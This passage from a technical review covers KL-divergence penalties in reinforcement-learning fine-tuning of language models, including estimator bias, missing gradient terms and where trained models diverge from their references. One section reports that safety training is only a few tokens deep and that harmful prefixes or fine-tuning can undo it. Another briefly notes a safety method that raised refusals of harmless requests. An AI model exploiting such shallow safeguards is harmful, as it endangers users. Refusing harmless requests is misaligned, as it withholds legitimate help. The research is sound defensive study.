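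This changes which tokens the penalty falls on. Under k2, a token's penalty weight is its log-ratio δ, while under k3 it is 1 − e^(−δ), which never exceeds 1. If the trained model makes a token 50 times as likely as the reference does, the weights are 3.9 for k2 and 0.98 for k3. If the reference makes it 50 times as likely, they are −3.9 and −49. So k3 in the loss penalizes the model weakly for raising the probability of a token that was unlikely under the reference, and strongly for lowering the probability of one that was likely.

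It also changes the optimum. Tang and Munos give the distribution that maximises reward under the forward penalty as βπ_ref/(λ − r), where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a model makes one choice, and the reference earns a reward of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 otherwise. At a β of 0.5, the standard objective raises the chance of reward from 30% to 76%, and the forward version raises it to 71%. At a β of 0.05, the standard objective gives unrewarded outputs a total probability of about five in a billion, while the forward version gives them 3.4%.

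The difference may not matter much in short training runs. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems and found that k3 and the correct token-level gradient gave a similar trade-off between reward and divergence. They suspected the model had stayed close enough to the reference for the two directions of KL to be almost equal. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence between them, which starts out large. The correct gradient steadily reduced this divergence, but k3 reduced it only slightly.

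Moving k3 into the reward is an unsafe fix. In the "Yes" and "No" example, the penalty would be 2.39 whenever the model sampled "No" and only 0.14 whenever it sampled "Yes", so reinforcement learning would push the model further towards "Yes" and away from the reference. The average slope is −2.25, which has the wrong sign. Putting k1 in the reward gives the correct slope of 2.20.

The training library verl offers a better repair, a variant that reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives another, an unbiased gradient estimator that computes the divergence exactly at each position instead of sampling it. But Tang and Munos point out that differentiating each token's penalty separately gives an incomplete gradient, even when every penalty is exact.

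### The missing term

The omission concerns the effect of a token on later ones. The gradient of the divergence between whole responses starts as an average, over responses the model writes, of every log-ratio multiplied by the gradient of every token's log-probability. Pairs in which the log-ratio comes first average to zero, since the later token had no influence on it. The remaining pairs split into two groups:

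$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\delta_t\,\nabla\ln\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\Big(\sum_{s>t}\delta_s\Big)\nabla\ln\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big]$$

A correct token-level penalty in the loss supplies the first group and omits the second. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* for a broad family of penalties that includes KL and k3. The omission remains even when the model being updated wrote every response, so outdated samples are not the cause.

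The two-word example from the first section shows the effect. There, the models diverge by a further 0.693 nats after "No" and not at all after "Yes". If the continuations stay fixed and the penalty is the only influence on the first word, minimizing the full penalty makes the model say "Yes" two thirds of the time, because "No" leads to extra divergence. The local penalty leaves out that later divergence, so minimizing it makes the model say "Yes" half the time.

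In general, with everything after a token held fixed, the local penalty's error in the log-odds of two choices equals the difference in the KL divergence that follows them. The error is small in the two-step example with Fan and colleagues' simplified rule, which drops the same term, but it could be much larger in long texts. If one opening leads to 500 tokens of reasoning and another to 50, both at 0.01 nats per token, the KL divergence that follows differs by 4.5 nats. The local penalty then leaves the odds of the longer route about 90 times too high.

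### What restoring it did

GRPO's normalisation makes it hard to fix this by putting the penalty back inside the reward. Yao and colleagues show that for right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation makes training maximise 2 arcsin √p for each prompt, where p is the chance of a correct answer. A penalty inside the reward is also divided by the standard deviation, so its strength varies from prompt to prompt. In their experiments, every run with the KL penalty in the reward collapsed.

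They attribute the problem to the mismatch between the normalised reward and the penalty. That explanation seems incomplete, since their derivation shows that the average update for any one prompt still points towards a higher value of reward minus β times KL. Groups with identical rewards may matter more. If all the answers in a group are correct, the model learns nothing from them under ordinary GRPO. When the penalty is included in the reward, the answers' rewards differ only because of their log-ratios, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels β. The model then gets a full-strength update, however small β is. The experiments used groups of five, so a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time would produce five correct answers about 59% of the time.

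Their alternative, FRPO, computes GRPO's advantage from the correctness reward alone, then, at each token, subtracts β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. This adds about ten lines of code. They trained three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on about 12,000 mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks, mainly using pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct.

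The largest model (30 billion parameters) did best with FRPO on all six benchmarks. It scored 96% on MATH500 and 45% on the 2025 AIME competition, compared with 90% and 22% when the penalty was in the loss. It also kept a higher token entropy, and its policy drifted less by the team's measure. But the 4-billion-parameter model did better with the ordinary loss penalty on four of the six benchmarks, and on all six by average accuracy. Results for the smallest model were mixed.

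These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the missing term, because FRPO also uses k1 instead of the k3 in GRPO's usual loss penalty, and corrects the penalty for small changes in the model since it generated the responses. The ordinary loss penalty was also an inconsistent baseline. It did better than no penalty on every benchmark at 4 billion parameters and worse on every benchmark at 30 billion. Although k3 is the wrong estimate to use in FRPO, replacing k1 with it made no consistent difference on the smallest model, where each did better on three benchmarks.

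Tang and Munos made a cleaner comparison in their imitation experiment, where they kept the same log-ratios and added the missing term. The 8-billion-parameter model then approached the larger one faster than it did with the best token-level penalty, and methods that reduced the noise sped this up further. This is good evidence that the term matters when divergence is large. However, the experiment had no reward, so it can't show how much the term matters in ordinary preference fine-tuning.

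### Value methods

The missing term adds noise because the weight of the first token in a 1,000-token response contains 1,000 log-ratios, most of which have little to do with that token. PPO reduces this noise with a value function, a part of the network that predicts the total reward, minus penalties, remaining after a given point.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, built the penalty into the prediction itself. Their method, KLQ, learns an action value, which is the expected total after choosing a particular token. They write it as

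$$Q(s_t,y_t)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}+V(s_t)$$

This rearranges the optimal policy from the soft-value recursion. Training adjusts Q to match the totals that the model's own responses achieve. The language model's probabilities are part of Q, so this also trains the language model. At each token, the prediction error is the immediate reward plus the next state's value, minus V(s_t) and βδ_t. The divergence at the next position cancels, which avoids a sum over the whole vocabulary.

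Summing these errors from a token to the end gives r − βΣδ_s − V(s_t), which is the weight from the penalty-in-reward method with V as a baseline. KLQ therefore has the same objective and KL penalty as that method. Setting KLQ's parameter λ below 1 gives less weight to later errors, so later penalties affect earlier tokens mostly through the learned values. This reduces noise, but a poor value function will then give a wrong estimate of the penalties that follow from an early choice.

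Brown and colleagues proved that KLQ's updates match those of a modified PPO. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter language model on summarising Reddit posts and answering in dialogues, KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards at similar divergences. GPT-4o mini, as the judge, preferred KLQ's outputs at every penalty coefficient tested. But that comparison used only 32 prompts per dataset, and the team describes the experiments as preliminary.

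### Length, discounting and tokenization

A response's KL divergence is a sum over its tokens, so tokens on which the two models agree add nothing to it. If the sum is divided by the response's length, those tokens lower the penalty because they make the response longer. The effect on training depends on which other terms are also divided.

The original GRPO formula divides each response's loss by its number of tokens. This scales the reward and the penalty equally, so the balance between them at each token stays the same. But a token in a 100-token response counts ten times as much in the update as one in a 1,000-token response. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch instead gives every token equal weight.

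If a developer divides only the penalty by response length, subtracting β times the average log-ratio from the reward, a total divergence of 5 nats lowers the reward by 0.05β in a 100-token response and by 0.005β in a 1,000-token one. The effective coefficient is β divided by length, so a model can lower its penalty by padding an answer with predictable text.

Discounting multiplies a reward or penalty that comes k tokens later by γ^k, where γ is at most 1. Brown and colleagues note that the token penalties add up to the divergence of the whole response only when γ is 1, the value they used for language models. A smaller γ shrinks the final reward more than it shrinks an early penalty. For responses of a fixed length, this is equivalent to using a penalty coefficient of β/γ^k for a token k places before the end. With γ at 0.99, the coefficient for a token 500 places from the end is about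 150 times the last token's, which holds the opening of a response close to the reference.

Tokenization also affects the average penalty per token. Splitting a word into three pieces doesn't change its total divergence, as long as both models use the same pieces. If the choice of word contributes 0.368 nats, most of that usually comes from the first piece, since the rest are predictable. But the average per token falls to 0.123. When training averages only the penalty over tokens, the same divergence is therefore penalized less in a language whose words the tokenizer splits into more pieces.

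Token boundaries also determine which choices a local penalty can reflect. In the two-word example, the local penalty led to one half because the choice that incurs the KL penalty came one token after "No". If the tokenizer combined "No" and each continuation into a single token, that choice would be part of the first token, and the same local penalty would lead to the correct two thirds.

### Writing an answer and deciding whether to revise it

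*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases a theory of self-correction on how the penalty scales with length. The theory divides a reasoning model's output into attempts at the problem, each L tokens long, and decisions about whether to stop or try again, each treated as one token. The KL penalty contains L log-ratios for each attempt and one for each decision. If the log-ratios are similar in size, an attempt's penalty is about L times a decision's, or 100 to 500 times for typical reasoning.

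Unlike the penalty, the reward is spread evenly, with every token in a response getting the same advantage. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty keeps the text of a model's attempts close to the reference but barely constrains the decision whether to revise them. Reinforcement learning should then mainly improve the model's judgement about when to revise. They argue that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written examples, fails to teach that judgement because it resembles a KL penalty with no reward to offset it.

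Their experiment supports part of this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers, using either GRPO or supervised examples that included corrections. On three-digit by six-digit problems, the GRPO model was right 90% of the time and the supervised model 49%. On three-digit by nine-digit problems, the figures were 34% and 0%.

The team then estimated how often each model's attempts are correct, how often it accepts a correct attempt, and how often it rejects a wrong one. Both models accepted nearly all correct attempts. On the harder problems, the GRPO model still rejected 40 to 60% of its wrong attempts, while the supervised model rejected almost none. For a model whose attempts are right 20% of the time, accepting every correct attempt and rejecting half of the wrong ones would raise overall accuracy to 33%.

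None of this shows that the KL penalty is responsible. The experiment compared reinforcement learning with supervised learning and did not vary the penalty, whose coefficient was only 0.001. The inference that longer attempts are more constrained is also weak. It assumes similar log-ratios at every token, which is a poor assumption given how few positions changed in *Sparse but Critical*. Even where a long attempt does accumulate more divergence, each nat is penalized at the same rate β as a nat at the decision, so a larger total doesn't increase the penalty for the next change to the attempt.

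A worked example of the asymmetry in the paper's appendix contains two errors, and correcting them reverses the result. The example gives the penalty's gradient as 0.186 for the attempt and 0.079 for the decision to revise. The calculation multiplies the whole answer's log-ratio by the answer's length of eight tokens, but by the chain rule that log-ratio is already the sum of the eight tokens' log-ratios. It also reverses the sign of the log-ratios. With both errors corrected, the same response gives 0.003 for the attempt and 0.021 for the decision.

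The more basic problem is that the paper's argument counts only the immediate penalty on a decision to revise, although its own equations also include the penalty on what follows. The theory puts the penalty in the reward, so later log-ratios count against earlier tokens. Choosing to try again therefore incurs the penalty for the whole next attempt, while stopping does not, and this discourages revision. If another attempt adds 3 nats, the penalty makes the optimal odds of revising about 20 times lower than the expected reward alone would justify.

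A penalty in the loss comes closer to what Zhao and colleagues describe, because the decision to revise isn't penalized for the attempt that follows. Their training runs do put the penalty in the loss, using k3. Their conclusion may therefore hold for their method, but for a different reason than the one they give. The attempt's length would matter because the local gradient omits the later penalty, and putting the penalty in the reward would restore it. To settle the question, one could train the same model with the penalty in the reward, in the loss and switched off, and count how often each version revises wrong answers.

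## Where fine-tuned language models depart from their reference

In theory, a trained model diverges most from its reference at the steps that determine most of the reward. Researchers look for these steps by feeding the same text to both models and comparing their next-token distributions at each position. The clearest results come from models trained to solve math problems or refuse harmful requests.

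### Most positions barely change

*Sparse but Critical* gives the most detailed picture for mathematics. The Qwen Pilot Team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it on problems with checkable answers, one using DAPO and the other using SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe with tighter constraints. Each trained model answered every problem in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition 32 times, and the team compared its next-token distributions with the original model's along those answers.

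The measure was the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, so a few extreme tokens can't dominate an average. For small changes, it is about a quarter of the KL divergence. Moving "Yes" from 50% to 90% gives a KL divergence of 0.368 nats and a JS divergence of 0.10. The team calls a position highly divergent when its JS divergence is above 0.10.

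The models generated their answers with top-p sampling at 0.7, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 70% of the probability. The team applied the same cut before measuring divergence, which can distort the result. If the top token falls from 99% to 72%, the cut leaves only that token in both distributions and the measured divergence is zero, although the KL divergence from the reference is 0.70 nats. For the "Yes" example, the cut doubles the JS divergence from 0.10 to 0.22. The team therefore repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions, and most positions still showed almost no change.

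Divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions under SimpleRL, compared with 83% under DAPO. In both cases, average divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. The researchers link the early peak to choices about the overall approach, and the late rise to the answer's format and where the response stops.

Divergence within individual responses is much less orderly, with spikes throughout. Even when the average is high at the start, most of the total divergence can come later. The first 2% of a 3,500-token answer is 70 tokens, which would account for only a tenth of the total even at five times the average divergence per token.

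The original model was already confident at most of the positions that barely changed. SimpleRL mainly changed positions where the original was uncertain, while DAPO also overturned some confident predictions. Even at highly divergent positions, more than 80% of the DAPO model's top tokens were already among the original's three most likely, and only about 5% had a probability below 1% under the original.

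Supervised fine-tuning of the same original model on 42,000 written reasoning examples changed far more. Divergence rose across the entire response, though it was still higher near the start. This fits the training objective, because imitation training scores every token of the example, while a reward for a checked answer depends only on the final answer.

### Swapping tokens between the two models

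A large change in the model's token probabilities may not affect accuracy, so the team tested whether the divergent positions account for the gain in accuracy. In forward cross-sampling, the original model generates the answer, but the trained model samples the next token wherever the JS divergence exceeds a threshold. The original model then continues from that token. Reverse cross-sampling swaps the two models' roles.

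The table gives the swaps needed to reach roughly the trained model's accuracy, or to fall back to roughly the original's. It counts only swaps that changed the token.

| Test | Trained model | Direction | JS threshold | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Forward | 0.03 | 3.9% (38) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 0.05 | 5.0% (29) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
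| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Forward | 0.08 | 7.8% (280) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Reverse | 0.06 | 10.1% (173) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Forward | 0.05 | 1.5% (13) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 0.05 | 4.7% (31) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Forward | 0.10 | 6.5% (230) | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Reverse | 0.08 | 9.9% (181) | 32% | under 4.5% |

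Some recovery is guaranteed, because with a threshold of zero the trained model would draw every token on which the two differ, and the mixture would be the trained model. The experiment shows that the many smaller differences below the threshold contribute little to accuracy.

The team also capped the number of swaps, after which the main model finished alone. Accuracy rose or fell gradually as the cap increased, so no single token accounts for the change. Many of the swapped tokens would look interchangeable to a reader, but they led to different reasoning and answers.

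### What sparsity says about a penalty

DAPO has no KL penalty, so a penalty cannot explain why its changes are sparse. One likely cause is that confident predictions are hard to change. Reinforcement learning raises a sampled token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. A token at 99% therefore gets one-fiftieth the increase of a token at 50%, and a large share of tokens in mathematical reasoning have a probability of at least 99%.

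Clipping can also change how unevenly the divergence is spread across positions, even though it doesn't involve the reference model. In DAPO, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set fraction above its value when the model generated the response. When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this limit at 20% instead of 28%, fewer positions changed, but the most divergent ones changed more.

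Even a uniform KL penalty would probably fall mostly on a small minority of tokens. But the results don't establish whether adding a penalty would remove some of the changes from fine-tuning or shrink them all. SimpleRL's changes are sparser than DAPO's, but the two recipes also differ in their training data and clipping.

Near-zero divergences can still add up over many tokens. *Sparse but Critical* considers mixtures that take tokens from one model but swap in another's wherever the KL divergence exceeds ε. It shows that the mixture's divergence from the model supplying the swaps is at most ε times the expected number of unswapped positions. With 3,500 such positions at 0.001 nats each, the total is 3.5 nats, as much as nine or ten changes like the one to "Yes".

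The team also tried using divergence to guide training, scaling each token's advantage by how far its distribution had moved from that of the previous update's model. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 42.5% to 45.1% when tokens that had moved a lot got more weight, and to 44.9% when tokens that had moved little got more. Since opposite weightings helped about equally, the experiment is poor evidence that training should concentrate on the divergent tokens.

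### Two tokens that change the rest of the answer

In some models, a much smaller part of the response accounts for most of the improvement. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, trained Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B for 300 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems. They measured the KL divergence between each trained model and its original, in both directions, on the trained model's own answers. It peaked at the first two tokens and stayed small afterwards.

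They then fixed the first two tokens of each answer without training the original models further. Starting Olmo's answers with a full stop and two line breaks, followed by "Okay", raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 test from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. Starting Qwen's answers with "Alright," raised its accuracy from 72% to 87%. They chose these openings by how well a model's sampled answers agreed with each other, without using the correct answers.

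Training made the same openings more common, raising the probability of Olmo's from 0.14 to 0.65 and Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58. Those shifts imply a KL divergence of at least 0.68 nats for Olmo and 1.20 nats for Qwen. The calculation groups all other openings together, so any change in their relative probabilities would add to these totals.

Such a small divergence can have a large effect because the opening selects a way of answering that the original model already has. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for a late stage of Olmo's training. Forcing answers to start with "Chicken" gave 2.4% accuracy on MATH-500 with the original data and 37.2% with the edited data.

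DAPO needed hundreds of swaps, probably because its original model had a different weakness from Olmo's. Olmo often gave a short answer with little reasoning, and two tokens could correct that. AIME problems are much harder than those in MATH-500, and longer reasoning may not be enough to solve them. Both studies found an early peak in divergence, but how much of the gain it explains depends on the model and the task.

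### Safety training and the opening of a response

The best-known case of early divergence comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the safety-trained chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models, using harmful answers that a different model had written to 330 harmful requests. Each chat model's KL divergence from its base model was much higher over the first few tokens of the answers than over later ones.

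A refusal usually starts with a stock phrase. Llama's chat model began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues started the original models' replies with such a phrase and let the models continue. Without a phrase, the original Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. With one, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the original Gemma model, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Even without safety training, these models had learned from ordinary text that a refusal seldom turns into compliance.

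Safety training can therefore succeed on ordinary tests by changing only the first few tokens of a response. But if those tokens don't begin a refusal, the later tokens follow nearly the same distribution as before safety training, so the rest of the response has little protection of its own.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. Human-written examples for supervised training don't include replies that start to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful continuation that the reward could discourage.

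In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add an explanation based on gradients. Once a refusal has begun, the original model already predicts the rest of it fairly well, so training on the later tokens changes the model little. They prove that if the original model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its next-token distribution is smaller than C√(2ε), where C bounds how strongly the parameters affect the network's raw scores.

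At a probability of 0.99, the bound is 0.14C. But the probabilities that Lyu and colleagues measured in two Llama models levelled off at around 0.5, where the bound is C and implies no reduction. They rose sharply after the first few tokens, so the mechanism is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish how large the effect is in real models.

### Holding the first five tokens in place

Further fine-tuning can undo safety training, even when the new data are harmless. After ordinary fine-tuning on a dialogue-summarisation dataset called Samsum, Llama's chat model gave harmful answers to 23.4% of the test requests, up from 1.5%. Qi and colleagues found that the largest gradients fell on the first few tokens, and proposed an objective that restricts change there:

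$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\sum_t\frac{2}{\beta_t}\ln\sigma\big(\beta_t\,\delta_t\big)\right]$$

Here x is a prompt, y is the example answer, σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and δ_t is the log-ratio from the per-token penalty, with the safety-trained model as the reference. The weight β_t is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones.

This objective multiplies each token's ordinary training gradient by 2σ(−β_tδ_t). The multiplier is 1 at the start, when the two models are identical, and shrinks as the example's token becomes more likely than it was under the reference. When the token is e (about 2.7) times as likely, the multiplier is 0.95 for a β_t of 0.1, 0.76 for 0.5 and 0.24 for 2. Because the multiplier is always positive, the objective only slows the model's movement towards the examples, whereas a separate KL penalty would also pull it back.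 Qi and colleagues nevertheless show that the objective can be derived from a reinforcement learning objective with a KL coefficient for each position.

They tested it on Llama's chat model with both harmful and ordinary training data. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the Samsum score measures word overlap with human summaries.

| Training | Harmful answers after training on 100 harmful examples | GSM8K accuracy after training on GSM8K | Samsum score after training on Samsum |
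|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.9% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| Tighter on the first five tokens | 4.6% | 37.4% | 50.1% |
| β = 0.1 throughout | 86.2% | 39.4% | 51.7% |
| β = 0.5 throughout | 7.2% | 34.8% | 49.8% |
| β = 2 throughout | 0.5% | 2.1% | 42.5% |

The comparison with a constant β = 0.1 is the most informative because only the first five coefficients differ. Raising them cut the rate of harmful answers from 86.2% to 4.6% and lowered the GSM8K score by two percentage points.

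The best uniform setting comes closer to the uneven schedule than that comparison suggests. With β at 0.5 throughout, the rate of harmful answers is 7.2%, and the GSM8K score is 2.6 points below the schedule's. The schedule's lead is larger on two other harmful datasets, where its rates of harmful answers are 8.1% and 10.9%, compared with 17.1% and 24.3% for the uniform setting. The total KL divergence isn't reported for any of these runs, so we can't tell whether the schedule uses a given amount of divergence better or permits a different amount.

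A learning-rate warm-up accounts for part of the result. The constrained runs raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, while the ordinary runs in the table did not. Without the warm-up, the schedule allowed 29.1% harmful answers on the harmful examples. On Samsum, the warm-up accounted for nearly all of the reduction in harmful answers. Ordinary fine-tuning with a warm-up allowed 3.8%, while the schedule allowed 3.2% with a warm-up and 23.1% without. On harmful data, the warm-up was not enough by itself. Ordinary fine-tuning with a warm-up still allowed 89.4% harmful answers after the 100 harmful examples. After the other two harmful datasets, it allowed 44.8% and 80.5%, down from 79.5% and 90.9% without a warm-up.

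### Spreading the divergence or moving it

Another response is to extend safety training to later tokens in the answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama's chat model on examples that begin with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. Divergence from the original model rose at later positions. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued with harmful content 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. Its win rate on a general helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

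Later work obtained a similar effect by training in stages. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much safety training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Over positions 20 to 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with the baseline and 9.0 with a staged curriculum. If these are natural logarithms, the curriculum made a token about 8,000 times less likely, compared with 27 times for the baseline.

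These figures are not nats of KL divergence. If a model cuts a token's probability from 50% to nearly zero and rescales the rest, its KL divergence from the original is about 0.69 nats, however small the token's remaining probability. Lowering that probability further can still matter for safety, because sampling many tokens gives many chances to pick an unlikely one.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) looks for tokens that the original model favours more than the safety-trained model does. Where such tokens persist late in a response, it attributes them to a weak training signal at those positions, in line with Lyu and colleagues.

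After safety training, late tokens in a harmful response can keep their old probabilities even when the network's internal activity indicates that the content is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into the middle of a response and examines the network's internal activity there. A linear boundary separates harmful from harmless responses, and the separation improves as the response gets longer. The signal is much weaker at the response's ordinary tokens. A small KL divergence late in a harmful answer therefore shows that safety training has changed the model's next-token probabilities little at that point, but the model may still have the information it needs to stop.

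*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) moved the divergence instead of spreading it evenly. Its models first assess the user's intent, then write an explicit decision to comply or refuse, then reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the correct decision in the last turn of a conversation. This training raised Llama-3.1-8B's average rate of safe replies on five tests from 66.3% to 90.4%, but it also raised the rate of refusing harmless requests on one test from 8.0% to 20.4%.

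With the same format, the model after training diverged from the model before training throughout the assessment. The divergence peaked near the decision and then faded. When Ma and colleagues removed the decision from the format, safety fell more than with any other change they tried. The decision now serves the purpose that the opening of a refusal served before, and the model writes it after assessing the request.

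The measured divergence depends heavily on the choice of reference. From the first token, the trained model diverges sharply from the base model, which starts answering at once, and it stays different throughout. The untrained model that uses the new format also diverges from the base model this way, so most of the divergence reflects the format. Only a comparison between the two models that share the format isolates the effect of training.

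### Whose text the measurement uses

The measured KL depends on the choice of text as much as on the choice of reference. A standard penalty uses the average KL over text that the trained model writes. Measuring on other text shows how the models differ in contexts that the trained model may hardly ever reach.

Suppose an original model refuses a harmful request 10% of the time, and safety training raises this to 99%. The two models agree on everything after a refusal, but if an answer starts to comply, the trained model diverges from the original by another 5 nats over the rest of it. The KL divergence at the opening is 2.22 nats. Only 1% of the trained model's own answers comply, so the later divergence adds 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 nats on average, and about 98% of the total falls on the opening. Measured on harmful answers alone, the divergence is 2.22 nats at the opening and 5 nats afterwards.

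Almost any model that refuses reliably will therefore look shallowly trained when measured on its own text, whether or not its safety training affects later positions. Qi and colleagues avoided this problem by using harmful answers, and the chat models still diverged little at later positions. That is much stronger evidence of shallow training than the same pattern on refusals would be. However, their figures don't measure each position's share of the KL penalty, because the chat models would almost never write those answers.

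Their measurements of later fine-tuning do use the fine-tuned model's own text, with the safety-trained model as the reference. The divergence was again largest on the first few tokens.

*Sparse but Critical* likewise compares each trained model with the original on text that the trained model generated. This is the right choice for finding where training changed the answers a model gives, but it complicates the comparison with supervised fine-tuning. The supervised model's answers follow the style of its training examples, and the original model was less certain about the next token in that text, so some of the supervised model's denser divergence may come from the unfamiliar style.

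*Features as Rewards* (2026) measures the original model's divergence from the trained model on the original's responses, and the reverse divergence on the trained model's responses. By the chain rule, the per-token divergences in each direction add up, on average, to the divergence over whole responses. The original model's responses show which patterns training removed, and the trained model's responses show which new ones it added.

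The 5-nat example also shows why a uniform penalty does little to prevent deeper safety training. At a β of 0.1, the divergence after a harmful opening lowers the objective by only 0.005, because the trained model produces such an opening only once in 100 responses. This rarity also divides the expected reward from improving those continuations by 100, so reinforcement learning gets only a weak signal to change them. Training on answers that begin harmfully removes that factor by making such openings common during training.

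## Penalties that differ from token to token

Several research groups have tried to improve on a uniform penalty by giving each token its own coefficient β_t. They differ on which tokens should get the largest coefficients. Some choose the tokens the model is sure about, some the tokens that make it lose variety fastest, and some the tokens at the start of the response.

A uniform KL coefficient already restrains confident predictions more than uncertain ones, so raising the coefficient on confident tokens widens that gap.

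### Holding confident tokens

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, tied the coefficient to the reference model's certainty:

$$\beta_t=\beta\left(\frac{H_{\max}-H_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t)}{H_{\max}}\right)^{m}$$

Here H_ref(s_t) is the reference's token entropy before token t, and H_max is the maximum entropy for its vocabulary. The fraction is 1 when the reference puts all its probability on one token and 0 when it gives every token equal probability. The exponent m sets how quickly the penalty fades as certainty falls.

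In one experiment, a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters learned to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out its working. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct sums with eight-digit numbers. Before reinforcement learning, the model got 49% of sums right when both numbers had eight digits. Its failures usually came from a few "critical tokens" where it had to copy an extra digit but instead treated the number as shorter, for instance by closing a bracket where a comma belonged. The reference model's certainty at these tokens was about 0.13 lower than elsewhere.

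The main experiment used an exponent of 150. If certainty is close to 1 elsewhere, it is about 0.87 at the critical tokens, and 0.87 to the power of 150 is less than one billionth. The rule therefore removes almost all of the penalty at those tokens, while a token with a certainty of 0.999 keeps 86% of it.

The model with the weighted penalty learned faster and kept a high probability of choosing correctly at the critical tokens. With the standard penalty, the model often slipped back towards its original predictions. But the evidence consists of learning curves. An appendix that averages nine runs reports only a slight advantage, with wide error margins, for exponents from 10 to 500. Performance dropped sharply at an exponent of 10,000, where a token with a certainty of 0.999 keeps only 0.005% of its penalty. This suggests that the model needed some restraint on its confident tokens.

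The exponent would need tuning for each new model because certainty depends on vocabulary size. An even choice between two tokens has a certainty of 0.85 in a vocabulary of 100 tokens and 0.94 in one of 150,000. The rule also doesn't help when the reference model gives a wrong token high probability, as Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge. It still applies nearly the full penalty rate to correcting the mistake.

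Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, applied a similar idea to larger models and problems with checkable answers. Their method, Archer, computes the entropy at each token of a response under the model that wrote it, and finds the 80th percentile τ. The coefficient is then

$$\beta_t=\begin{cases}\beta_{\text{uncertain}} & \text{if } H(s_t)\ge\tau\\ \beta_{\text{confident}} & \text{if } H(s_t)<\tau\end{cases}\qquad\text{with }\beta_{\text{uncertain}}<\beta_{\text{confident}}$$

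Archer takes the percentile within each response because responses differ greatly in their average entropy. With one threshold for a whole batch, a response with low average entropy could have as few as 4% of its tokens classed as uncertain.

The rationale for the split is that tokens the model is uncertain about determine the direction of an argument, while those it is confident about carry facts and basic skills that training should not change. The evidence for this is mostly a pair of word clouds showing which tokens have high and low entropy. The experiments test mathematics and programming, so they only indirectly check whether the model keeps its factual knowledge.

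A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with Archer averaged 59.1% on six mathematics benchmarks and 29.8% on two programming benchmarks, compared with 53.5% and 26.8% when trained with DAPO. These gaps reflect several changes at once, because DAPO has no KL penalty and Archer also gives uncertain tokens a wider clipping range. The separate tests on LiveCodeBench v5, a programming benchmark, are more informative.

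| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DAPO | 26.0% |
| Archer, no penalty on confident tokens | 26.6% |
| Archer, coefficient of 0.001 on confident tokens | 29.4% |
| Archer, coefficient of 0.005 on confident tokens | 26.2% |
| Archer, same clipping range for every token | 27.7% |

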